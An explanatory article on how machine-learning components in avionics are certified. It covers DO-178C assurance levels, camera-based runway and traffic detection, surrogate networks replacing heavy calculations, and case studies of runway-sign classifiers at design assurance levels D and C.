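# Image processing and complex algorithms as the first uses of machine learning in avionics, and how their safety is shown

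## How aircraft equipment is approved, and what a trained network changes

Avionics are an aircraft's electronic systems for navigation, communication, display, warning and control. Engineers traditionally write avionics software line by line. In machine learning, they instead fit a mathematical model, usually a neural network, to a large collection of examples, and the numbers this produces determine what the component does. Most of the first such components that companies and researchers proposed for aircraft would either read camera images, for instance to find a runway or spot other traffic, or replace a heavy calculation or a very large table with a small network that gives nearly the same answers.

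Before an airliner can carry a machine-learning component in service, an aviation authority must accept the evidence for its safety. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union. Both developed their methods for equipment that wears out and for software that a person can read, but a neural network does not wear out, and nobody can read it the way an engineer reads code.

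### Failure conditions and probability targets

A safety assessment starts from what a function does for the aircraft, whatever technology it uses. Engineers ask how the function could go wrong and how that would affect the aeroplane and the people on board. Each of these outcomes is called a failure condition. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current US guidance for large aeroplanes, divides failure conditions into five classes. For each class, the table lists the probability the FAA allows and the usual design assurance level, which is a grade of rigour for the development work.

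| Class | Effect | Average probability per flight hour | Design assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience at most | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly injuries | Order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | Order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
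| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The probability is an average. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the whole life of every aeroplane of the type by the total hours those aeroplanes fly. A target of 10⁻⁹ means one occurrence in a billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aeroplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulates 90 million hours, so most fleets of that size would retire without the condition ever occurring.

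These targets come from accident records and an assumed round number of failure conditions. The older European guidance, the Joint Aviation Authorities' *AMJ 25.1309*, started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about 10 per cent due to aircraft systems. That gives 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

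The FAA requires that a catastrophic condition have a low probability and that no single failure can cause it. If the applicant cannot show that a set of failures is independent, the FAA treats the set as a single failure. Two identical copies of a neural network will make the same mistake when given the same image, so the second copy protects against a broken processor but not against a misread image.

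A function that reports the runway's position from a camera image is classed by how the aircraft uses that position. If the position appears on a display in clear weather, and the pilot can see the runway through the windscreen, an error may cause little more than some extra work. If an autopilot follows the position down to touchdown in fog, and no other equipment on board can check it, the same error could destroy the aeroplane. The second use would need far stronger evidence, even though the network would be identical.

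### Design assurance levels and DO-178C

Probability targets work well for parts that break at random, because engineers can measure how often a pump or a circuit fails. But a mistake in software's requirements or code is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever certain inputs trigger it. The FAA calls this an error rather than a failure. In a simple system, engineers can find errors by testing every state or by direct inspection. In a complex system, they may be unable to list all the states, or there may be too many tests to run. For complex systems, the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned and systematic work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors.

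The design assurance level determines how much of this work is necessary. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), which reports on a joint project of aircraft and avionics manufacturers, the FAA and NASA, describes how engineers assign the level. They first assign one to the function according to its worst failure condition, then one to each piece of hardware and software that implements the function, taking account of redundancy in the design. For software, the level determines which objectives of the standard DO-178C the developer must meet.

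Suppose a conventional system has the requirement "warn the crew if the aeroplane descends below 500 feet with the landing gear up". Under the standard, developers refine this into more detailed requirements that specify which altitude source to use, how long the condition must last before the warning sounds, and what to do if the altitude signal is missing. They continue until a programmer can write code directly from the requirements. They also trace every requirement to code and a test, and every piece of code back to a requirement, so that they can identify any function that nobody asked for.

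The tests come from the requirements, not the code. Developers then measure structural coverage, meaning which parts of the code the tests have exercised. At level C the tests must execute every statement. At level B they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can independently change the decision's outcome. Code that the tests never reach points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code with no purpose. According to Redman and colleagues, tests based on requirements and a design open to inspection together support the claims that the software does what its developers intended and that it does nothing else.

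None of this produces a failure probability. Redman and colleagues point out that the safety assessment treats software purely qualitatively, assuming that work at the assigned level is enough to keep design errors from contributing to a hazard. A level A program therefore has no calculated failure rate, whether 10⁻⁹ per hour or any other value. Much of the dispute is about whether the assumption holds for a neural network.

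### Training, freezing and running an image network

*Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (Bello, Geißler and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence for building a deep neural network. Applied to the runway function, the steps are roughly as follows.

1. Engineers collect images and label each with the right answer, for example the positions of the runway's four corners in the picture. They divide the images into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
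2. They choose an architecture. A network consists of layers of simple units, and each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The brightness of the pixels goes in at one end, and eight numbers, two for each corner, come out at the other.
3. They train it. A computer runs batches of training images through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it, over many passes through the set. After each pass, the engineers check the error on the validation set. If it rises while the training error still falls, the network is fitting peculiarities of the training images.
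4. They measure the final network on the test set, which played no part in the fitting.
5. They may shrink it to fit an aircraft computer, by removing connections that matter little or by storing the weights with fewer digits.
6. They freeze it. From then on the weights are constants, and the developers turn the network into executable code for the aircraft's hardware.

The mathematics of the third step is short. Write the network as a function f(x, w) of an image x and the weights w, and let yᵢ be the correct answer for image xᵢ. One common measure of error is the average squared distance over the N training images,

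L(w) = (1/N) Σ |f(xᵢ, w) − yᵢ|²,

and each adjustment moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it: w ← w − η∇L(w), where η is the size of the step. Nothing in this procedure mentions edges, paint or asphalt. The formula contains only images, answers and weights.

In flight, the aircraft's computer evaluates f(x, w) for each new image with the weights w held constant, so the network does not learn. The AFE 87 group expected the first uses in commercial aviation to be frozen in this way, because a network whose weights changed in service would no longer be the one that the authority approved. The developer could still retrain the network on images that an operator recorded in service, but the new version would need to be verified and approved before it flew. According to Bello and colleagues, any alteration to the frozen network reopens the whole qualification process, so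 even shrinking the network after approval would require requalification.

### Deterministic and predictable

A function is deterministic if the same input always gives the same output. A frozen neural network can meet this condition because it is a fixed formula, but a network that keeps learning in service may not. Processors that add numbers in a varying order can produce slightly different last digits, but engineers can control for that. Redman and colleagues warn that claims of repeatability may not be trustworthy even for a fixed network, because nobody fully understands its internal states. This seems too pessimistic for an ordinary frozen network that takes one image at a time. Repeatability requires the same arithmetic each time, and an engineer can establish that without understanding what the weights represent.

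Repeatability is of little help here, because a camera in flight almost never delivers the same image twice. The output has to be right for images that nobody has tested, and determinism does not show whether it will be. Even a small grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² different forms. Conventional software also has far more possible inputs than anyone can test, but an engineer can read the code of the landing-gear warning and see that it handles 431 feet and 432 feet in the same way. Engineers cannot read a network like this, and Redman and colleagues note that a change in the input too slight for a person to notice can lead to a wrong output.

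They also adopt a conclusion from research on cars: a trained model usually has some error rate even on its test data, so designers must assume that it will sometimes be wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the qualitative treatment of software in DO-178C, which relies on finding and removing errors. A runway network that misplaces the runway in one test image out of a thousand has no faulty line of code to correct, and its developers know before approval that it will sometimes be wrong.

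### Where the chain breaks

"Report the runway's position" is a good requirement at the level of the aircraft. Engineers can add an accuracy, a maximum distance and a deadline for each answer, and classify the failure conditions as they would for any other instrument. But DO-178C also calls for lower-level requirements detailed enough to write code from, so someone would have to state which arrangements of pixels are a runway. Two converging straight edges describe many roads as well, and white threshold markings may be worn or covered with tyre rubber. Redman and colleagues cite the same difficulty from the car industry, where nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. Developers of a network skip this step and go straight from the one-line requirement to the network's weights, which cannot be traced individually to any sentence in the requirements.

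Structural coverage does not help, although a developer could easily achieve it. The code that runs a network is mostly a few short loops that multiply, add and compare with zero, so a handful of images will execute every line and take every decision both ways. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, which structural coverage does not measure because they are data. If someone replaced all the weights with random numbers, the same images could still give full coverage, even though the output would be nonsense.

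Researchers have proposed substitutes, such as neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that a set of tests activates. Redman and colleagues were not convinced by this literature, because each study they reviewed had its own criterion and the connection to established measures such as decision coverage was weak. Another problem is that an inactive unit does not correspond to any forgotten requirement, whereas an unexecuted line of code shows that a particular piece of logic lacks a test.

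The training data takes the place of the missing requirements. If every training image shows a runway with painted markings, the network may treat markings as part of what makes a runway, though nobody decided that it should. Redman and colleagues retell the story of a military classifier that appeared to separate enemy tanks from friendly ones but in fact separated overcast days from sunny ones. The page they cite calls the story an urban legend, so it is not evidence of how often this happens, but it illustrates how a network could pass its tests for the wrong reason. They conclude that a training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification, since it may be incomplete and nothing guarantees that it represents future inputs. In a 2026 paper on its approach to AI, EASA likewise holds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. The developer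 therefore has to account for how the images were chosen and labelled, as well as for the code.

A trained network creates a gap in the middle of the approval chain. Earlier in the chain, the classification of failure conditions works as before. Later in the chain, the code that executes the frozen network is ordinary software, and DO-178C applies to it with little difficulty. Some developers have still tried to apply the existing standard to real networks, and EASA has drawn up an extended, W-shaped development process to cover the gap.

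### The operational design domain

One partial replacement for the missing requirements is the operational design domain (ODD), a written statement of the conditions in which the trained component is meant to work. The term comes from self-driving cars, where it covers geography, road types, speeds, weather and similar conditions. In aviation, Bello and colleagues use "operational domain" for the system as a whole and "ODD" for the trained component. For the runway function, an ODD might specify daylight, visibility above five kilometres, a distance of 300 metres to three kilometres from the threshold, a normal approach angle and a paved runway with standard markings.

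Engineers use the ODD during development to decide which images to collect and to judge whether a data set is complete. In operation, it sets out what the system must check before anyone relies on an answer. This check matters because the FAA expects equipment needed for safe operation to work throughout the aeroplane's normal operating conditions. If the aeroplane may land at night but the network's ODD covers only daylight, the crew or another system has to recognise when the aeroplane is outside the ODD and have another way to find the runway.

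Writing an ODD is much easier than covering it with data. Ten conditions with five bands each make nearly ten million combinations, and no flight-test programme will photograph them all. Some influences are also easy to leave out, such as the scratched lenses, poorly calibrated sensors and gradual ageing that Redman and colleagues mention alongside the more obvious snow, fog and smoke. An image can satisfy every condition in the ODD and still be unlike anything in the training set, for instance because a low sun is glaring off wet asphalt. Meeting the ODD is therefore necessary for relying on the network, but not sufficient.

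### EASA's three levels

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning also classifies applications by how they divide work between people and machines. Level 1 is assistance to humans, Level 2 is human-AI teaming and Level 3 is advanced automation. Each level has two sublevels, which Bello and colleagues explain by how much authority the user has. The user keeps full authority at Levels 1A, 1B and 2A and shares it at 2B. At 3A the user steps in only when the system raises an alert, and at 3B the machine has full authority. EASA says Level 2 systems can make decisions automatically while a person oversees them.

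A display that shows the pilot an estimate of where the runway is would be Level 1. A system that used that estimate to steer the approach, with the pilot supervising, would be Level 2, and an aircraft that landed itself with nobody watching would be at the top of Level 3.

The EASA level depends on who makes the decision, while the design assurance level depends on how severe the worst failure would be. The two often rise together because a person who retains authority can catch mistakes. But a pilot flying in cloud with only one source of guidance has full authority and no way to check that guidance, so even a Level 1 display could have a hazardous failure condition.

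The 2024 paper covers Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed new issue that adds Level 3 and techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Binding requirements are further off. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the agency had yet to respond to public comments on its first proposed AI regulations, published in November 2025.

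## Why image processing and heavy calculations were proposed first

Engineers propose neural networks for aircraft for two main reasons, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Conventional engineering cannot readily solve some problems, such as seeing in poor visibility, and machine learning can do other jobs more efficiently. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who wrote the paper, work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so this is the view of companies that want to build such systems.

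Reading camera images is the main example of a task that conventional programming handles badly. Where conventional programming works but takes too much memory or time, developers propose a surrogate, a small network that replaces an existing calculation or table.

| Proposed function | Typical input | Output | What does the job without a network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing guidance | Camera image | Where the runway is in the picture | The pilot's eyes, radio beams or satellite navigation |
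| Traffic detection | Camera image | Where other aircraft are in the picture | The pilot's eyes, or radio replies from the other aircraft |
| Taxiing | Camera image | The taxiway centreline and any obstacles | The pilot's eyes |
| Position without satellite signals | Camera image of the ground | A match with a stored map | Motion sensors, radio beacons or a pilot with a chart |
| Collision avoidance | Distances, angles and speeds | A score for each possible manoeuvre | A very large stored table |
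| Landing distance | Speed, weight, flap setting, runway condition | The distance needed to stop | A performance calculation |
| Cruise level advice | Data about the aircraft and the flight | A recommended altitude | A long calculation |

### What "first" means here

Machine learning was used elsewhere in aviation before it was used for image processing and heavy calculations in avionics. Maintenance and flight-planning departments adopted learned models before any authority certified one as part of an aircraft. Aviation Today (2020) reported that MALORCA, a European research project, had developed a speech recognition tool for air traffic controllers. EASA's 2024 concept paper also lists many ground applications, including predicting climb and descent rates for traffic control and finding damage in X-ray and ultrasonic images of aircraft parts.

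Machine learning faces fewer obstacles on the ground than in flight. The computer can be as large as the job requires. A mechanic who doubts a prediction can open the panel and look, while a crew on final approach has only a few seconds and cannot check that way. EASA expects Level 1 systems to need no change to the maintenance rules, because a person still signs off each task and releases the aeroplane to service.

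Airliners have also landed automatically in fog for decades by following radio beams. Garmin's Autoland, a certified emergency system for small aeroplanes, steers by satellite position and stored airport data rather than by a neural network that processes images. Mobility Engineering's *Certified Machine Learning-Based Avionics* (2024), which presents the case of Daedalean, a developer of camera-based avionics, accepts that older technology can achieve most of the functions needed for full autonomy. It argues for machine learning in the tasks left to human pilots, such as spotting other aircraft and choosing a safe place to land.

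Even the proposals for onboard equipment included more than cameras and surrogates. EASA's concept paper works through four aircraft functions. Two of them, Daedalean's landing guidance and an automatic taxiing system studied with Boeing, use cameras. The other two are a tool that monitors the radio and suggests the next frequency, and a virtual assistant for the pilot. None of the four is a surrogate. But EASA assembled these cases with partner companies to test whether its guidelines were practical, so they are not a survey of what the industry was building.

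Much of the published work on cameras also involves one company, Daedalean. It supplied the landing system for its first joint project with EASA and, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*, the traffic detection system for the next one. It was also the FAA's partner in a study of landing guidance published in 2022. Other groups have chosen similar examples. *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* examines a braking system that relies on a vision network, and Paul, Prince and colleagues, in a report for the FAA, use an AI-assisted system for aligning an aircraft with the runway. These choices are decent evidence that researchers regard such tasks as natural test cases, but weaker evidence of what manufacturers would try to certify first. Manufacturers seem to have put a calculation first. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First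 AI System Certifications*, expected the first applications to be runway overrun warnings, followed by traffic detection.

### Why a camera, and why a network behind it

In Daedalean's landing system, a neural network performs only two of the 22 functions in EASA's breakdown, which shows how little of a camera function needs machine learning. A camera on the aircraft's nose supplies colour images of 512 by 512 pixels. Conventional software prepares each image, and the network finds the runway in it. The software then crops the image to the part containing the runway, and the network works out the runway's outline from the crop. Finally, conventional software calculates where the aircraft is relative to the runway, smooths the result over successive images and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is to the side of the correct path, or above or below it.

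The network finds the runway's four corners in the picture, a step for which engineers have no equations. The calculation that follows is ordinary geometry. If engineers know the runway's real dimensions and the camera's optics, the positions of the corners in the picture determine where the camera is. They can write this calculation as equations and check it by hand.

A programmer can write rules to recognise a runway, using code that looks for sharp changes in brightness and fits straight lines to them. On a clean runway in even light, this may well find the edges. But roads, worn markings, shadows and snow each need another rule, and the rules begin to conflict. A network learns from examples instead of relying on this growing list of rules, which is probably the best reason for using one here.

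Deep networks were also the obvious tool by the time aviation companies took an interest. From 2012 onwards they clearly outperformed older methods in public image-recognition contests, and developers could build on the results. Daedalean trained its network with TensorFlow, a free software library. But a contest entry could win while getting several pictures in a hundred wrong, and most of the pictures showed everyday objects at close range. Engineers chose deep networks because of these results, but the results provide very little evidence about whether the networks can meet a target of one hazardous failure in ten million flight hours.

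Cameras are also attractive because they don't depend on equipment outside the aircraft. An instrument landing system requires transmitters beside the runway, and many small airfields have none. Collision warning on airliners depends on transponders, which are radio units that reply to signals from other aircraft or ground stations, and a glider or balloon may not carry one. A camera can in principle detect both an airfield without transmitters and a glider without a transponder.

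This benefit is limited for landing. EASA's case covers only daylight and weather good enough for the pilot to fly by eye, when the pilot can see the runway too. Radio guidance is most valuable in cloud, where an ordinary camera can't show the runway. The system could still provide a second check on a clear day or a substitute when other equipment fails, and Daedalean describes the FAA project as an assessment of its system as a backup to other navigation. A backup for lost satellite signals would have to work without them. EASA's breakdown of the landing system includes receiving GPS and terrain data from the aircraft, so a developer who claimed the system could work without satellite signals would need to demonstrate it.

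Image data is easy to record. An operator can mount a camera and collect pictures on every flight, and a person can label a landing image by marking the four corners of the runway. But a large number of images may include little variety. An aircraft flying at 60 metres per second covers the last three kilometres of its approach in 50 seconds, and a camera taking ten pictures a second will record 500 images, all of one runway in one kind of weather. Daedalean therefore divided its data by runway and by landing, so that the test set would not consist only of runways the network had already seen. Traffic is harder to record, because close encounters are rare and a company may have to stage them with a second aircraft.

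Finally, a camera system can begin as a display that the pilot is free to ignore. EASA puts the landing system at Level 1A for this reason. The same paper assumes, however, that the system could contribute to failure conditions up to hazardous, which normally call for design assurance level B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will not at first accept trained components at level A or B. For the system to qualify, a developer might have to restrict how pilots use the display or add independent equipment that catches its errors.

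A surrogate can also be limited to an advisory role. For its trial with the FAA, Collins Aerospace deliberately chose a low-risk function at level D, in which a small network recommends a cruising altitude. The wish to leave the pilot in charge therefore explains why early proposals were modest, but it is not a reason to prefer cameras over surrogates.

### How small another aircraft looks

Traffic detection sounds like the task that vision networks had already mastered, but the objects are far smaller than those in most photographs. Take a camera with a 60-degree field of view spread across 4,096 pixels. Each pixel covers on average

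60° / 4,096 ≈ 0.0146°, or about 0.000256 radians.

At long range, the angle that an object fills is roughly its size divided by its distance. For a light aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan, 3 kilometres away, this gives

10 / 3,000 ≈ 0.0033 radians, and 0.0033 / 0.000256 ≈ 13 pixels.

Seen head-on, a fuselage 1.5 metres wide covers about 2 pixels. The wings span 13 pixels, but if they are 20 centimetres thick, they fill only about a quarter of a pixel in height and appear as a faint darkening of one row. With an ordinary flat-sensor camera, the wingspan covers only about 12 pixels in the middle of the picture, because its lens gives more pixels per degree to the edges.

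If each aircraft flies at 60 metres per second, they close the 3 kilometres between them in 25 seconds. Motion may not help the network much either, since an aircraft on a steady collision course stays at the same place in the picture and only gets larger. Shrinking the image from 4,096 pixels across to 512 to save computing time would be a mistake, because the wingspan would then cover fewer than 2 pixels and the fuselage a quarter of one.

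A runway 45 metres wide at the same distance would be about 59 pixels wide in the full image. That makes it much easier to find, but landing guidance must also be precise. If software estimated distance only from the runway's apparent width, an error of one pixel would change the estimate by about 50 metres.

### What a surrogate is for

Some collision-avoidance systems choose a manoeuvre by looking it up in a table. Before the aircraft flies, a large computer works through possible encounters and scores each available instruction, such as "climb" or "turn left". On board, the system measures the encounter, finds the nearest entries in the table and picks the instruction with the best score.

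The table's size is a problem because it grows very quickly with the number of quantities that describe an encounter. Suppose there are five, perhaps the distance between the aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and the designers divide each into 50 steps. That makes 50⁵, or 312.5 million, encounters. With five possible instructions and four bytes for each score, the table takes up 6.25 gigabytes. A network with five inputs, six layers of 50 units and five outputs has only 13,305 adjustable numbers, which fit in about 53 kilobytes. A real system might need several such networks to be accurate enough, but they would still take up far less memory than the table.

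*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) uses an example of this kind, a collision-avoidance system called PYCASX that uses neural networks for compression to save memory. The Collins cruise-level function similarly replaces an algorithm that requires a lot of calculation with a compact network, to save computing time.

Processing camera images, by contrast, increases the demand for computing power. The first layer of a typical image network slides small filters across the picture. With 32 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, that layer alone needs about 226 million multiplications for a 512 by 512 image. The entire small collision network needs about 13,000. EASA and Daedalean concluded from their second project that running such image networks on an aircraft requires complex hardware, which the developer must also get approved.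 A surrogate may be able to run on a processor the aircraft already has.

### What a runway overrun warning computes

A runway overrun awareness and alerting system (ROAAS) warns the crew when the aeroplane may not be able to stop before the end of the runway. EASA's *Explanatory Note to Decision 2020/001/R* (2020) explains why the agency requires one on new designs of large aeroplane. Runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the end or side of the runway, made up 30 per cent of non-fatal airline and cargo accidents over the preceding decade. The system must alert the crew both in flight and on the ground.

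The physics is a matter of energy. An aeroplane of mass m moving at ground speed v has kinetic energy ½mv², and the brakes, air resistance and reverse thrust must remove all of it. If together they slow the aeroplane at a constant rate a, the stopping distance is

s = v² / 2a.

Suppose an aeroplane touches down at 70 metres per second with 1,700 metres of runway left. On a dry surface it might slow at 2 metres per second squared and stop in 1,225 metres. On a wet surface, at 1.5 metres per second squared, it would need 1,633 metres, leaving 67 metres. A tailwind of 5 metres per second would raise the ground speed to 75 and the stopping distance on the wet surface to 1,875 metres. The aeroplane would run off the end of the runway, so the system should already have sounded an alert.

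A real calculation is longer because the deceleration changes as the aeroplane slows and, before touchdown, the system must also predict where and how fast the aeroplane will land. The Brazilian manufacturer Embraer has a version of this system for its E2 airliners. According to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026), it takes account of speed, mass, flap setting, braking capability and the state of the runway, and repeats the calculation throughout the final approach. After an alert, the crew can abandon the landing or, if the aeroplane has already touched down, change how they brake.

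Public sources describe the machine-learned part of such a system only roughly. Brazil's National Civil Aviation Agency, ANAC, announced in December 2025 that Embraer's ROAAS uses frozen multi-layer perceptrons, plain networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. ANAC says these networks allow fast, accurate calculations with little memory or processing and generate the information the system needs for its alerts. The agency does not list the networks' inputs and outputs or name the calculation they replace.

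This sounds like a surrogate, especially given the emphasis on memory and speed, but the description would also fit a network trained on recordings of real landings. ANAC does not name the aircraft model, and neither *Runway Overrun System Approved for Embraer’s E2 Airliner by EASA* (Donald, 2026) nor *Embraer E2 jets win EASA certification for ROAAS safety tech* (Asian Aviation, 2026) mentions a neural network when describing the E2 system. It is therefore only a reasonable guess that ANAC and the two articles describe the same product.

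EASA's requirement that a ROAAS perform energy-based calculations may also help explain why heavy calculations were proposed first. Two manufacturers asked the agency to drop the requirement, and EASA refused. Any developer seeking European approval therefore has a physical calculation, which is the natural choice for training a network and comparing its results with.

### What a trusted reference makes possible

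If g(x) is the original calculation and f(x) is the network that imitates it, where x is the list of inputs, the developer can compute the error |f(x) − g(x)| for any x, including situations that no aircraft has ever been in. In the collision example, a computer that made a million comparisons a second would check the network against all 312.5 million encounters in about five minutes. This would leave values between the steps of the table unchecked, but for some networks of this size mathematical proof can cover those too.

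Image processing has no function g that calculates the right answer from an image. The answer comes from a person who marks the corners, or from GPS and radio guidance, which have errors of their own. Each new test case needs a new picture and a label for it, so the developer can measure the error on a sample of images but cannot calculate it for any image they choose.

The inputs of a surrogate also have names and ranges, so engineers can write requirements about them. One requirement might be that a higher speed must never reduce the predicted stopping distance, other things being equal. An equivalent requirement for a camera would have to begin "for every image that contains a runway", and engineers would again have to specify a runway in pixels. If a surrogate fails its requirement for some range of inputs, the developer can use the original calculation for those inputs, provided the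 aircraft's computers have room for it. A vision network has no original calculation behind it, so its backup has to be another sensor or the pilot.

A surrogate with a small average error can still be unsafe when the result is close to a decision threshold. In the wet landing above, the aeroplane had 67 metres to spare out of 1,700, so a network that overestimated the stopping distance by 5 per cent would raise a false alarm. A network that underestimated it by 5 per cent could fail to raise an alarm when the runway was too short. Similarly, a small error in collision scores can change which instruction is chosen when two score almost equally.

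Agreement with the reference also does not show that the reference is correct. If the input lists a wet runway as dry, the original calculation and a perfect surrogate will both give 1,225 metres, and both will be wrong. Engineers have long dealt with this problem in conventional equipment, and the network adds nothing new to it.

Verification therefore depends more on whether a reference exists than on whether the input is an image. A network that learns climb rates from recorded flights takes in ordinary numbers, but no formula gives the right answer for a flight that never happened. A simulator can supply a kind of reference for images, because the program that draws a runway already contains the exact position of its corners. The developer can then produce unlimited labelled images, but can only use them to measure the network's errors on simulated runways.

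## Case studies: trained image classifiers under the existing software rules

DO-178C has fewer objectives at the lower design assurance levels. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) lists 71 for level A, 69 for level B, 62 for level C and 26 for level D. Most of the objectives that a neural network cannot meet, such as tracing each detail of the design to a requirement, apply at level C but not at level D. Engineers who wanted to show that a network complied with the existing standard therefore began with level D, the usual level for functions whose failure has only minor effects.

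### The level D analysis

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2021), in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, reviewed the level D objectives of DO-178C and concluded that a frozen network can meet all that apply. Their argument depends on treating the trained network as the low-level requirements, which DO-178C expects to be detailed enough to write code from. Engineers normally write these as well as the high-level requirements, which state what the software must do. In this workflow, they write only the high-level requirements, train a network to meet them, and give the finished network to the programmers to implement.

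A programmer can work from a network in this way because the network consists of simple arithmetic. There is also a precedent in model-based development, where engineers build an executable model of a function and produce the code from it. DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C, covers this practice.

The rest of the argument has four steps.

1. At level D, the developer must show that the software meets its high-level requirements. These are in ordinary words and numbers, so ordinary reviews and tests are enough.
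2. Nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements or check them by reading. But the weights are now low-level requirements, and level D has no objectives for tracing or checking those.
3. Level D does not require structural coverage.
4. Planning, version control and quality assurance work much as they do for other software, although the data sets are larger.

This does not solve the traceability problem. Dmitriev and colleagues say that a network cannot meet the traceability objectives, and claim only that failing to meet them has no effect at level D.

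Whether a network's weights comply with DO-178C also depends on how the developer classifies them. The standard has a category for data files that change how software behaves without changing its code, such as configuration tables, and a file of weights seems to fit. But the developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file, even at level D. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this impossible for a large network, so they do not use the category.

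### A sign classifier at level D

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, tried the method on a network that finds the signs beside runways and taxiways. The network takes images from a forward-facing camera as the aircraft taxies, draws a box around each sign, and classifies it as a red mandatory sign or a yellow information sign. Conventional text-recognition software then reads the sign, but the case study covers only the network.

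The engineers imagined three uses for it. In the first, which they place at level D, it reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them. In the second, at level C, it warns the crew about a "do not enter" sign and applies the brakes if they do not react. In the third, at level B or A, it helps steer an aircraft that taxies by itself.

The researchers found no public collection of airport sign images, so they made their own with the flight simulator FlightGear. A script moved the viewpoint around the signs at four American airports, in different weather and at different times of day, and labelled each picture. They kept 500 of about 1,000 pictures, shuffled them, and used 55 per cent for training, 15 per cent for validation and 30 per cent for testing. They also took about 50 real images from YouTube videos of aircraft taxiing and labelled them by hand.

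The network was YOLOv2, a well-known design for finding objects in pictures, and it took images of 128 by 128 pixels. It had to detect more than 95 per cent of the signs. A detection counted if the class was right and the network's box overlapped the true box by more than half. The tests also included darkness, poor visibility and objects that had writing on them but were not signs. The engineers sorted the test images into folders named after the requirements, so that a reviewer could check that every requirement had a test.

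At first the network did worse on the test images than on the validation images. The engineers examined the failures and found that some conditions had too few training images and some labels were badly placed. They corrected both problems and repeated the process until the network passed. Its final score on the simulated and real test images combined was above 99 per cent.

They then compared their work with 11 level D objectives for development and verification. They addressed eight through written requirements, reviews and tests. They left out the other three, on software architecture, loading the code and compatibility with the aircraft's computer, because a network raises no special difficulty there.

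The test score is weaker evidence than it looks. Shuffling the pictures means that the same sign can appear in both the training and test sets, seen from slightly different positions. Daedalean avoided this problem by dividing its images by runway. Repeated testing also weakens the evidence, because when engineers adjust the training until the score is high enough, part of the improvement may be specific to those test images. In ordinary software, the corrected line of code explains why a repeated test passes. There are also very few real images. A network that missed an average of one real sign in 50 would still have a 36 per cent chance of detecting 50 out of 50.

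### Two networks for level C

The objectives for low-level requirements apply at level C, so the argument from the level D analysis no longer works. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) addressed the version that can brake the aircraft and added a second network to detect the same signs.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, built on a 19-layer network, finds signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, built on a 50-layer network, first proposes regions and then classifies them |
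| Programming tools | MATLAB | Python |
| Simulator for the training images | FlightGear | X-Plane |

Different people developed the two networks. A conventional program, the safety monitor, compares their outputs. If both networks give the same class and their boxes overlap enough, it passes on the first network's answer. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. The measure of overlap for two boxes A and B is

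IoU = area of (A ∩ B) / area of (A ∪ B),

which is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. On the FlightGear test images the average was 0.66. The engineers set the limit at 0.32, so that the system would give an answer more than 95 per cent of the time. This is a loose limit. Two boxes of the same size still pass if one is half a width to the side of the other, since the overlap is then 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.33.

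The design is meant to let each network count as level D while the whole system counts as level C. Aircraft designers already do this with conventional equipment, reasoning that two dissimilar items are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. How far that holds for networks depends on how often they make the same mistake. Suppose each network misses one sign in 100. If the misses are independent, both networks miss the same sign once in 10,000. If half of each network's misses come from something that causes both to miss, such as snow on the sign, the rate rises to about once in 200.

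Dmitriev and colleagues removed several sources of error shared by the two networks. They report how closely the networks agree but not how often both are wrong. Both networks learned mainly from simulated pictures, so they may have trouble with the same real ones. If neither network reports a sign, the monitor has no boxes to compare. A missed sign is the dangerous failure because the system is supposed to stop the aircraft at a runway.

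The study examines 23 objectives that either apply at level C but not at level D or come from DO-331. According to the study's text, the two-network design justifies five of them, but the detailed list shows four, plus one that was left out of the study.

| What the engineers did | Objectives | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Met the objective directly | 14 | Reviewing the requirements, and testing the networks to show that they comply |
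| Tested the network model, not the final code | 4 | Showing that the code complies with the low-level requirements |
| Relied on the two-network design | 4 | Tracing low-level requirements, test coverage of those requirements, statement coverage |
| Left the objective out | 1 | Test coverage of the data and control links between parts of the software |

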